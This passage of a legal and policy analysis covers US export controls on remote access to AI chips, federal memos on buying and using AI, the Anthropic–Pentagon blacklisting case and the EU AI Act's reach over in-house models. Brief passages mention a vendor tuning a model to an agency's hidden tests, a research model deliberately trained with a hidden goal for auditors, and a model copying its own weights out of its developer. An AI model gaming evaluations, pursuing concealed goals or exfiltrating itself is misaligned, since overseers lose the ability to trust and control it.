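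BIS can reply that it regulates the chips, not the service. Export law has long let it restrict what a foreign buyer does with a controlled item after delivery, and running the chip for a prohibited customer is one such use. This position is stronger than the one the department took in June, when it could not identify any controlled item the customer held. It is weaker against operators that bought their chips when BIS was telling the industry that renting out computing power was outside its rules. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition those operators would break by continuing.

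BIS also says that the October 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements. On its reading, chips were "for" a restricted company if that company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. There is no minimum size, so the rule could cover a site with 100 chips if a Chinese firm used 60. BIS invites companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and according to the first National Law Review article, probably few companies in the region would have guessed that the ban existed.

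BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this wording as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

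Within days, Nvidia had put orders from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia on hold, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). One source said the pause would last until the government explained how to get licences. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Dechert also warns lenders that a data centre without a licence may lose the customers whose rent was supposed to repay its loan.

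Legal commentary in early December, including Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), still described the rule in its original form. BIS can revise the rule after the comment period, and Morrison Foerster expects comments on the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres.

Foreign governments may object that Washington is deciding whom their companies can serve. Chen argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that the restrictions could damage relations between the United States and Singapore more than the latest tariffs. He points out that the American government had known about remote access for years. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Washington accuses of sending Nvidia chips on to China, had advertised remote access on its website. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

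The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. The first National Law Review article explains that chips in an American data centre have never left the country, and that an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. Under this rule, a Chinese company that is not allowed to rent 758 H100s in Johor could rent them in Virginia. An American developer that trains and runs a frontier model on its own chips in Texas also needs no licence, whatever it uses the model for.

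## US federal agencies: one set of rules for buying AI and another for using it

On 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued separate memos on how agencies buy AI (M-25-22) and how they use it (M-25-21). Each replaced a memo from the Biden administration. The memos bind agencies, not companies, so a supplier takes on duties only through its contract.

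### Which uses need safeguards

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memo on use, requires most agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list. Its stricter duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

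The memo on buying AI takes its definition of high-impact AI from M-25-21, but its footnote changes "a principal basis" for a decision to "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. If an official gives equal weight to an AI summary and a doctor's report, the summary meets the M-25-21 definition but arguably not the footnote's. The M-25-21 wording should prevail, but a purchasing officer who relied on the footnote could leave out contract terms that the agency needs later.

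M-25-21 also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits, hiring for federal jobs, and identifying criminal suspects. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for all their high-impact uses. They must stop any such use that lacks the required safeguards.

### A claims model from tender to daily use

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits buys a model from Harrow, the imaginary developer, to read claimants' medical records and recommend whether to approve each claim.

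Under the memo on buying, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the agency starts by bringing together staff from different fields, who might include specialists in purchasing, privacy, security and civil rights. They list the risks and make a first judgement on whether the system will have high-impact uses, as a model for benefit claims almost certainly will. When practicable, the agency must disclose this judgement in its tender so that bidders know what documents they will have to supply. It must also test the systems on offer as far as it can before choosing one.

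The contract with Harrow then needs terms on several subjects:

- **Data.** Harrow may not use the agency's non-public data, or the model's answers, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.
- **Testing.** The agency must be able to check the system regularly, for example every quarter, and Harrow must give it the access and time to do so. The agency should keep its test data hidden from Harrow, which could otherwise tune the model to the test.
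- **Lock-in.** The terms must reduce the risk that changing supplier becomes too expensive. They can let the agency move its data and models elsewhere, for instance, or require Harrow to pass on what a successor would need to know.
- **Use.** The contract must ensure that the system can meet the safeguards in M-25-21.

Before caseworkers use the model, an official has to authorise it as an information system, and the agency must test it under M-25-21. If Harrow won't reveal the model's inner workings, the agency can run sample claims through the model and study the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the model's purpose, expected benefits, data quality, costs and possible effects on people's rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and another official signs to accept the risk.

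Once the model is in daily use, the agency must train the caseworkers, have people oversee the decisions, and monitor the results for faults in the model and changes in how staff use it. Claimants must be able to get a timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal. The agency can use an existing appeals process for this.

The contract restricts Harrow's own work mainly through its term on data. It does not govern what Harrow does with the model in its own offices, and an agency that never buys from Harrow has no such contract with it.

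### How an agency can leave the safeguards out

An agency can decide that an AI use on the list of those presumed high-impact is not high-impact. An official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB sees the full explanation only if it asks. This is still better than the 1966 US animal welfare law, which let a laboratory decide when research had begun without recording the decision.

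In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, told agencies how to decide whether a use of AI in recruitment is high-impact. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not treat the AI's output as a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the applicant's records and the reasoning before adopting it. If the official just approves the output, the use is high-impact. OPM therefore considers AI help with evaluating individual applicants generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) cites a critic who thinks agencies' published inventories already reflect similar reasoning.

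OPM's test is sensible, but its result depends on staff habits, which can change. Suppose the benefits agency applies the same test. At first its caseworkers read every medical file and form their own view, so the agency records its use of Harrow's model as not high-impact. A year later, facing a backlog, they approve most recommendations without opening the file. The use is now high-impact, although the agency has bought nothing new and Harrow has not changed the model. M-25-21 requires such monitoring only for uses that an agency already counts as high-impact, so the agency might not notice the change.

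The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are also exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. When possible, people affected by a pilot must be able to choose whether to take part.

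All these decisions stay inside the executive branch. M-25-21 gives members of the public no rights, so someone refused benefits could appeal the refusal but could not sue the agency for skipping its impact assessment.

### The memo on "unbiased AI"

OMB added to the purchasing rules in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), known as M-26-04. The memo carries out an order by President Trump against "woke AI" and requires agencies to put two principles into contracts for large language models. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and it must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

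The duty applies to every language model that an agency buys, whatever the use. A tool that summarises security incidents needs the terms as much as a public chatbot does. The agency must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. It must also ask for a summary of how the model works and how the developer tested it, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. If a supplier refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract.

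Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo's text supports both criticisms. All of the minimum information comes from the vendor, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", before extending them at the latest. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, the Defense Department sent its buyers standard wording for these terms on 20 October 2026. That was seven months after agencies were due to update their purchasing policies.

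### What falls between the memos

M-25-22 follows contracts and M-25-21 follows uses, so AI can reach an official's desk under one memo and not the other.

| What the agency has | M-25-22, on buying | M-25-21, on use |
|---|---|---|
| A claims model under a new contract | Applies | Applies |
| A claims model under a contract from 2024 | Applies once the agency extends the contract | Applies |
| An AI feature in ordinary word-processing software | Generally does not apply | Applies |
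| A caseworker's free chatbot account | Has no negotiated contract to work through | Applies, but the agency may not know about the account |
| A model in a national security system | Does not apply | Does not apply |

M-25-22 exempts common commercial products that contain AI but have substantial other purposes, so agencies don't have to run a special tender for a word processor that corrects spelling. But the supplier can add an assistant to the same product in an update, and caseworkers may start using it to summarise medical records. If those summaries become a principal basis for decisions, M-25-21 requires testing and an impact assessment before the use begins. The agency would have to do this without the contract terms that normally give it access for testing and protect its data. Even for specialist AI systems, agencies only have to consider requiring suppliers to warn them about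 new features.

Free chatbot accounts are harder to control. M-25-21 recommends that each agency adopt a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, and OPM requires agencies to process job applicants' data only in authorised tools. An employee who breaks such a rule by using a free account accepts the chatbot company's standard terms, and the agency has no chance to negotiate a ban on training with its data. That use probably won't appear in the agency's inventory either.

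Neither memo applies to national security systems. In federal law these include systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, but not routine administration such as payroll. The exemption depends on the system as well as the agency. M-25-21 covers the Defense Department's ordinary hiring software, for example, although the department does not have to list its individual uses of AI. Exempt systems are subject to other policies, including a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 called for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of frontier models from foreign adversaries.

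### What audits and inventories show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. The lists from 15 of those agencies contained incomplete or inaccurate data. In July 2025 GAO reported that uses of generative AI at selected agencies had risen about ninefold, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

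Both audits cover the period before the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards in M-25-21, so they cannot show whether those safeguards work. They are evidence that agencies struggled to keep track of their AI while their use of it grew quickly. An inventory also reveals little about compliance if an agency has wrongly classed a use as low-impact.

The number of overlapping documents may be part of the difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and suppliers had trouble working out when during a purchase to assess risks and impacts. M-25-22 now calls for a first judgement before the tender, and M-25-21 requires the full assessment before use. An agency that leaves the serious analysis until then may already have signed a contract for a system it cannot safely use.

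### Anthropic's limits on military use

The contract terms in M-25-22 mainly protect the customer. Sellers also use contract terms to restrict customers, and companies that release a model only to selected partners rely on similar restrictions. The EU's AI Act puts some duties directly on business customers, but in the United States a supplier's terms are often the main limit on what a customer does with a model.

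The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of its dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September of that year, it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

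The department argued that it should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier's restrictions could make Claude fail when the military needed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 President Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security.

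On 4 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in two notices, each under a different law. Unlike cancelling a contract, the designations also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

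### Two laws and two results

Anthropic challenged one notice in California and the other in Washington. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the two laws involved. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under that law and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's free speech rights by punishing it for criticising the government.

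The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

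The majority read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works. Anthropic had said that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". In their view, the law was concerned with Anthropic's actions rather than its motives. They concluded that the designation resulted from a dispute over a contract term, not from the company's views on AI safety.

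The law normally requires the department to warn a supplier and let it respond before designating it. The department had not done this, but the majority treated the failure as harmless because it thought a warning would not have changed the decision.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems more natural, since the other acts on the list, such as sabotage and extracting data, are ones a supplier would commit against the customer's wishes and probably in secret. Under the majority's reading, the law could apply to almost any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests.

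The department had a reasonable case for no longer buying Claude. A military commander needs to know that software will work, and voters can hold a government to account for its decisions on war more easily than they can a company. It is less clear why the department needed to restrict its contractors too. A contractor that uses Claude to debug logistics software is unlikely to run into a restriction on autonomous weapons. But the majority accepted that no milder measure would have dealt with the department's concern.

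The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove it only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing, and the ban covers their work on that contract. A company could therefore keep using Claude for unrelated commercial work, but it should be ready to prove that this work is separate from the contract.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear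 the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### Contract terms as a control on the customer

A contract clause works only if the seller finds out about a breach and is in a position to act on it. A supplier that hosts the model can check for breaches, but it may be unable to see how the model is used on a customer's classified network. Restrictions that the supplier trains into the model still work there, and the appeals court accepted that they could limit the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. But these restrictions are imprecise, because a model given a batch of location records may be unable to tell a lawful search from mass surveillance.

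M-26-04 requires agencies, including the Defense Department, to ask for a developer's acceptable use policy before they buy a language model, so they can choose another supplier if they object to its restrictions. For national security systems, the memo only encourages this. But if a customer can also designate the seller a security risk, the seller has to weigh each restriction against the business it could lose from other customers.

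M-25-21 exempts national security systems, so it mostly does not cover the uses that Anthropic's two limits concerned. Without those limits, surveillance law and the department's directive on autonomous weapons would still have applied. The department can revise its own directive, but it would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change a contract term.

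## The EU AI Act and models kept inside the company

The American memos on federal AI bind suppliers only through contracts, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 binds companies directly, wherever they are based. The Act has rules on both the supply and the use of AI. But its rules for the most capable models depend on whether the developer has "placed" the model on the EU market, and the Act does not state whether a developer can do that just by using its own model. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides and thinks a developer usually can, but calls the question open. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

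### Systems, models and two triggers

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The model is the trained component, and a system combines the model with whatever else is needed to do a job, such as a user interface. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a powerful model to a jet engine and a system to an aircraft. In practice, the line between model and system is uncertain and easy to cross. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), researchers who put a demo of their work on a website may already have made a system.

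A company's duties for an AI system depend mostly on what people use it for. Using it to rank job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan counts as "high-risk" and brings heavy duties, while most other uses bring few or none.

The duties for a model depend on its capabilities. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines. The provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a model and places it on the market, must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its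 risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

Article 3 defines two events that can trigger the Act's rules. A company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place systems on the market, put systems into service, or place general-purpose models on the market, but it does not mention putting a model into service.

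That omission matters because writing code is not a high-risk use. If only the rules on systems applied to a developer's in-house coding assistant, the developer would have almost no duties. The duties that address the assistant's more serious dangers, such as the duty to test whether it could automate AI research, come from the rules on models.

### The argument for coverage

Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations and never releases it. Engineers in Harrow's Dublin office use the model through a coding tool.

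The first step in the argument is that Harrow's tool is an AI system, since the Act's definition does not depend on whether the users are customers or staff. Harrow built the tool and supplied it to its own engineers in Ireland, which fits the words "for own use in the Union". Harrow has therefore put the system into service, and Article 2(1)(a) applies even if the company is Californian.

Two other provisions support this conclusion. Article 2(1)(b) covers "deployers" established or located in the Union, and the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal use. The Dublin office meets that definition. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it. If the tool ran only in California and engineers there sent its code to Dublin, Harrow might still come under the Act through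 this provision. However, both provisions concern systems, so neither imposes the duties for models.

Recital 97 is meant to fill that gap. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Harrow built its model into its coding tool, so on this reading it placed the model on the market when the Dublin engineers first got the tool.

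Pistillo expects this reasoning to cover most in-house use. A model can do little work until its developer connects it to an interface, company files and computing power, and at that point it is part of a system. Only a model that the developer never built into a working system would not be covered.

The recital makes an exception for a developer's own model if it serves "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to outsiders, and if this use does not affect people's rights. A model that books Harrow's meeting rooms would probably qualify. A model that ranks Harrow's job applicants would not, because it affects their rights. A model that writes code for a product that Harrow sells is harder to classify. The engineers could write the code themselves, only more slowly, but the model looks more essential as they come to depend on it.

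The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. This follows from a later sentence of the recital, under which such models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Harrow's model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so Harrow could not use the exception unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. Harrow could use the exception for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

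The exception also strengthens the argument that the Act covers in-house use. If in-house use could never count as placing a model on the market, the drafters would have had no reason to exempt some of it.

### How much weight a recital can bear

The main objection is that a recital can clarify a legal rule but cannot itself be one, as the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held. A developer could therefore argue that Article 2(1)(a) deliberately leaves out putting models into service, and that Recital 97 cannot add it.

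Pistillo applies the same principle, that a recital cannot override an article, to Recital 109. That recital seems to exempt anyone who develops or uses a model for scientific research, which is broader than the exemption in the Act's articles, so he rejects that reading. His use of Recital 97 is easier to defend, because that recital explains a phrase in Article 2(1)(a) without contradicting it. Still, the definition of that phrase refers to supply "on the Union market", and few people would describe giving a tool to their own engineers that way.

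He also considers an argument that does not rely on the recital. The Commission's general guide to EU product law describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 law on deforestation covers goods that a trader uses in its own business. If "placing on the market" is as broad in the AI Act, a developer can place a model on the market by supplying it to itself. Pistillo doubts that a court would go this far, because this reading would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

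Another argument rests on the law's purpose. If the Act left out in-house general-purpose models and the systems containing them, it would exclude the models most likely to cause serious harm while still covering a developer's in-house systems built on weaker, more specialised models. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR estimate that the best in-house models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. He acknowledges, however, that the Act's duties for models are lighter than those for systems in general, so its drafters may have wanted to ask less of model developers here as well.

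### The exclusions for research

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. A developer that uses its in-house model to run AI experiments might rely on this exclusion.

Pistillo replies that the words "specifically" and "sole" make this exclusion narrow. The developer must have built the model for scientific research and must use it for nothing else, so a general model that also drafts contracts does not qualify. Recital 25 adds that any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. It also treats "product-oriented" research separately, and excludes it only until the company puts the resulting system into service or places it on the market.

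The Act does not define scientific research or product-oriented research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. He takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. Training a small model for a laboratory experiment would be scientific research, while finding ways to run the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

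Pistillo accepts that scale is an unreliable test, because the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale. Purpose can also be unclear, since a general discovery may end up in the next commercial model. A developer could also cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. That reading would cover far more work, but it does not transfer easily to the AI Act because the GDPR does not set product-oriented research apart as the Act does.

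Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo treats this as a rule about timing. It covers the work that produces a model, whereas Article 2(6) covers research that uses one. On his reading, Harrow's training runs are outside the Act, but the exclusion ends when the Dublin engineers start using the finished tool. Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.

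The definition of a general-purpose model poses a harder problem for Pistillo. Article 3(63) leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could claim that a model it never releases, and uses only to develop other models, always stays at this stage. Pistillo's answer again depends on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a working system and puts that system into service.

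It is also hard to say when development ends. Anthropic's staff used unfinished snapshots of Opus 4.6 for weeks, which a developer could call testing and a regulator could call deployment.

### The Commission's position

The Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a developer places a model on the market, even without releasing it, by using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union. But according to the FAQ, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. No court had ruled on in-house models by December 2026.

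The Commission's documents do not fully settle its view either. The 2024 answers rule out the exception for every model with systemic risk, while the FAQ's summary of the 2025 guidelines repeats only the tests of essential processes and people's rights. In one passage of the FAQ, the duty to notify the Commission applies to providers "developing a model with systemic risk", but in another it concerns models that the provider intends to place on the EU market. A developer with no plans to release its model would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second.

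This dispute matters much less for a model that the developer intends to release in Europe. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and applies the provider's duties from then on. If Harrow trained a model in January, used it in-house for six months and launched it in Europe in July, the company could not ignore the risks of those six months. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, and the deadline can fall long before launch.

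### Three in-house models

The argument that the Act applies is strongest for the Dublin coding model. Harrow uses it in the Union for ordinary commercial work, through a working system. Neither research exclusion applies, and the model is too large for the internal-process exception. A court that used Recital 97 to interpret "placing on the market" would probably hold that Harrow owed all the duties for a model with systemic risk.

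Harrow's second model designs experiments and trains the successor to Harrow's public model. It runs on servers in Virginia, and only staff in the United States use it. Harrow has not put anything into service in the Union, so Article 2(1)(a) does not obviously apply. If the Act did apply, Article 2(6) would not exempt Harrow, because the work is product-oriented.

If the American team sent the system's findings to colleagues in Dublin who acted on them, the Act might apply to the system under Article 2(1)(c). Pistillo gives a similar example. Harrow would take on few duties as a result, since automating AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses. To impose the duties for models, the Commission would have to argue that using a model for work essential to a product sold in Europe places the model on the Union market, wherever the work happens. The guidelines leave some room for that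 argument, but it would extend European law to much of what goes on inside American laboratories, and a court might well reject it.

The successor would come under the Act when Harrow launched it in Europe, and the Commission might then learn something about the Virginia model. The EU's code of practice for these models would require Harrow's report on the successor to describe how Harrow planned to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. However, the Virginia model would already have trained the successor by then.

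The third model exists only for safety research. It is a small model that Harrow trains to have a hidden goal so that its auditors can practise detecting such goals. Pistillo gives such experiments as an example of scientific research because they take place under controlled conditions and do not directly improve a product. Article 2(6) very likely exempts the model.

That answer is less certain if Harrow started from a copy of its commercial model, which it did not develop specifically for research. Pistillo notes that Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, so building the surrounding system for research may be enough, but he leaves the point open. Harrow would certainly lose the exemption if it later used the model for other work.

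Harrow makes the first decision about whether it can rely on Article 2(6), just as American laboratories made the first decision under the 1966 animal welfare law. The Act does not require a company to tell anyone that it is relying on the article, but a European regulator or court that finds out can overrule the company.

### The Code of Practice

A provider can show that it meets the Act's requirements by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has accepted as adequate. According to METR, companies that have signed the Code's safety and security chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

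Signatories must write a safety framework that explains how they assess risks and decide which are acceptable, and must share it with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They assess four kinds of risk: cyber-attacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must test for it. They may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

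Under the Code, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations and a helpful-only version. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. A signatory should normally bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. It should bring them in again at least every six months for its most capable models.

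Under the Code, a company's security measures must at least protect its models from insiders and from outsiders who do not work for a state, such as criminals. Insiders here include a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) lists four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and includes a detailed checklist for assigning them. Assigning these roles could matter for in-house use, because otherwise the research team that wants a new model might also be the only group to judge whether colleagues can use it safely.

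Only some of the Code's documents depend on a release.

| Document or duty | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not tied to each release; the signatory updates it as needed |
| Risk assessment | Throughout the model's life, including development |
| Security measures | Throughout the model's life, and possibly stricter in later stages |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
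| Model Report | Before the signatory places the model on the EU market |

The Model Report is the most detailed document. It describes the model's design and abilities, explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, and records the tests, the safeguards and any involvement of outside evaluators. Kwon and Casper observe that for in-house systems the main document is the framework, which is much more general. The AI Office can therefore read how a company plans to judge its models without learning what it concluded about a model its staff already use.

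Under Pistillo's reading of Recital 97, Harrow would place a model on the market when its Dublin engineers first use the coding tool, so it would have to submit the Model Report before that date. The report would then arrive in time to affect in-house use, but it would be harder to prepare because developers keep changing models they use in-house. The Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but Kwon and Casper point out that the provider decides what is material.

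### Business customers

The Act's rules on use apply to Harrow's customers as well. The bank that bought online access to Harrow's model to summarise contracts would have few duties, because that is not a high-risk use. It would have more duties if it used a system to judge whether people could repay loans, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

If Harrow had sold the bank a system made for that purpose, the bank would be a deployer under Article 26. It would have to follow Harrow's instructions and have trained people with real authority oversee the system. Any data the bank fed into the system would have to be relevant and sufficiently representative. If the bank had reason to think the system was dangerous, it would have to stop using it and inform Harrow and the authorities. It would also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell loan applicants that it was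 using AI in decisions about them. An employer that uses a high-risk system at work must first inform its staff and their representatives.

But this bank bought a general tool and changed its purpose. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one this way takes on a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's standards. Unlike the sales-only law in the earlier example, the AI Act imposes heavier duties on the bank for changing the tool's use than for buying it.

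These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until December 2027 the bank can rank loan applicants without meeting Article 26, although data protection and banking law still apply.

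The Act already limits some uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as reading workers' emotions and scoring people on their social behaviour. Since August 2026, businesses have also had to make certain disclosures about AI, for example when they publish realistic fake images or video. Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

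All these rules apply to a developer that uses its own system. If Harrow used its unreleased model to rank job applicants in Dublin, it would be both provider and deployer of a high-risk system from December 2027. The Act therefore covers in-house AI most clearly in specific uses that affect individuals, and least clearly in the developer's research.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. The AI Office promised that during that year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

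Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and other information from a provider. For an evaluation, it can ask for access to the model through an online interface or to the source code. It can fine a provider for refusing that access or giving false information.

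The AI Office says it has relied mainly on informal technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026, according to guidance described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It would use its formal powers if the discussions fell short.

Some of those powers would achieve little against a model with no customers. Withdrawing it from the European market would not stop the developer's staff from using it elsewhere. Requiring the provider to reduce a serious risk would be more useful, and a fine would be a threat to any developer that sells other models in Europe. But a developer could challenge either by arguing that it had never placed the model on the market. The question would probably reach the Court of Justice through a dispute of that kind.

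The Commission also has to know that a model exists before it can ask about it. Kwon and Casper list the risk that it won't know as one of three gaps in the regulation of in-house AI, along with unclear scope and one-off assessments of models that keep changing. The duty to notify the Commission at 10^25 operations would help most, if it applies to models that a developer does not plan to release. Otherwise the Commission depends on incident reports, its discussions with companies, and employees who come forward, for whom the AI Office has an online whistleblower tool. METR notes that EU law protects employees from retaliation if it governs their employment contracts, which would cover an engineer in Dublin but usually not one in Virginia.

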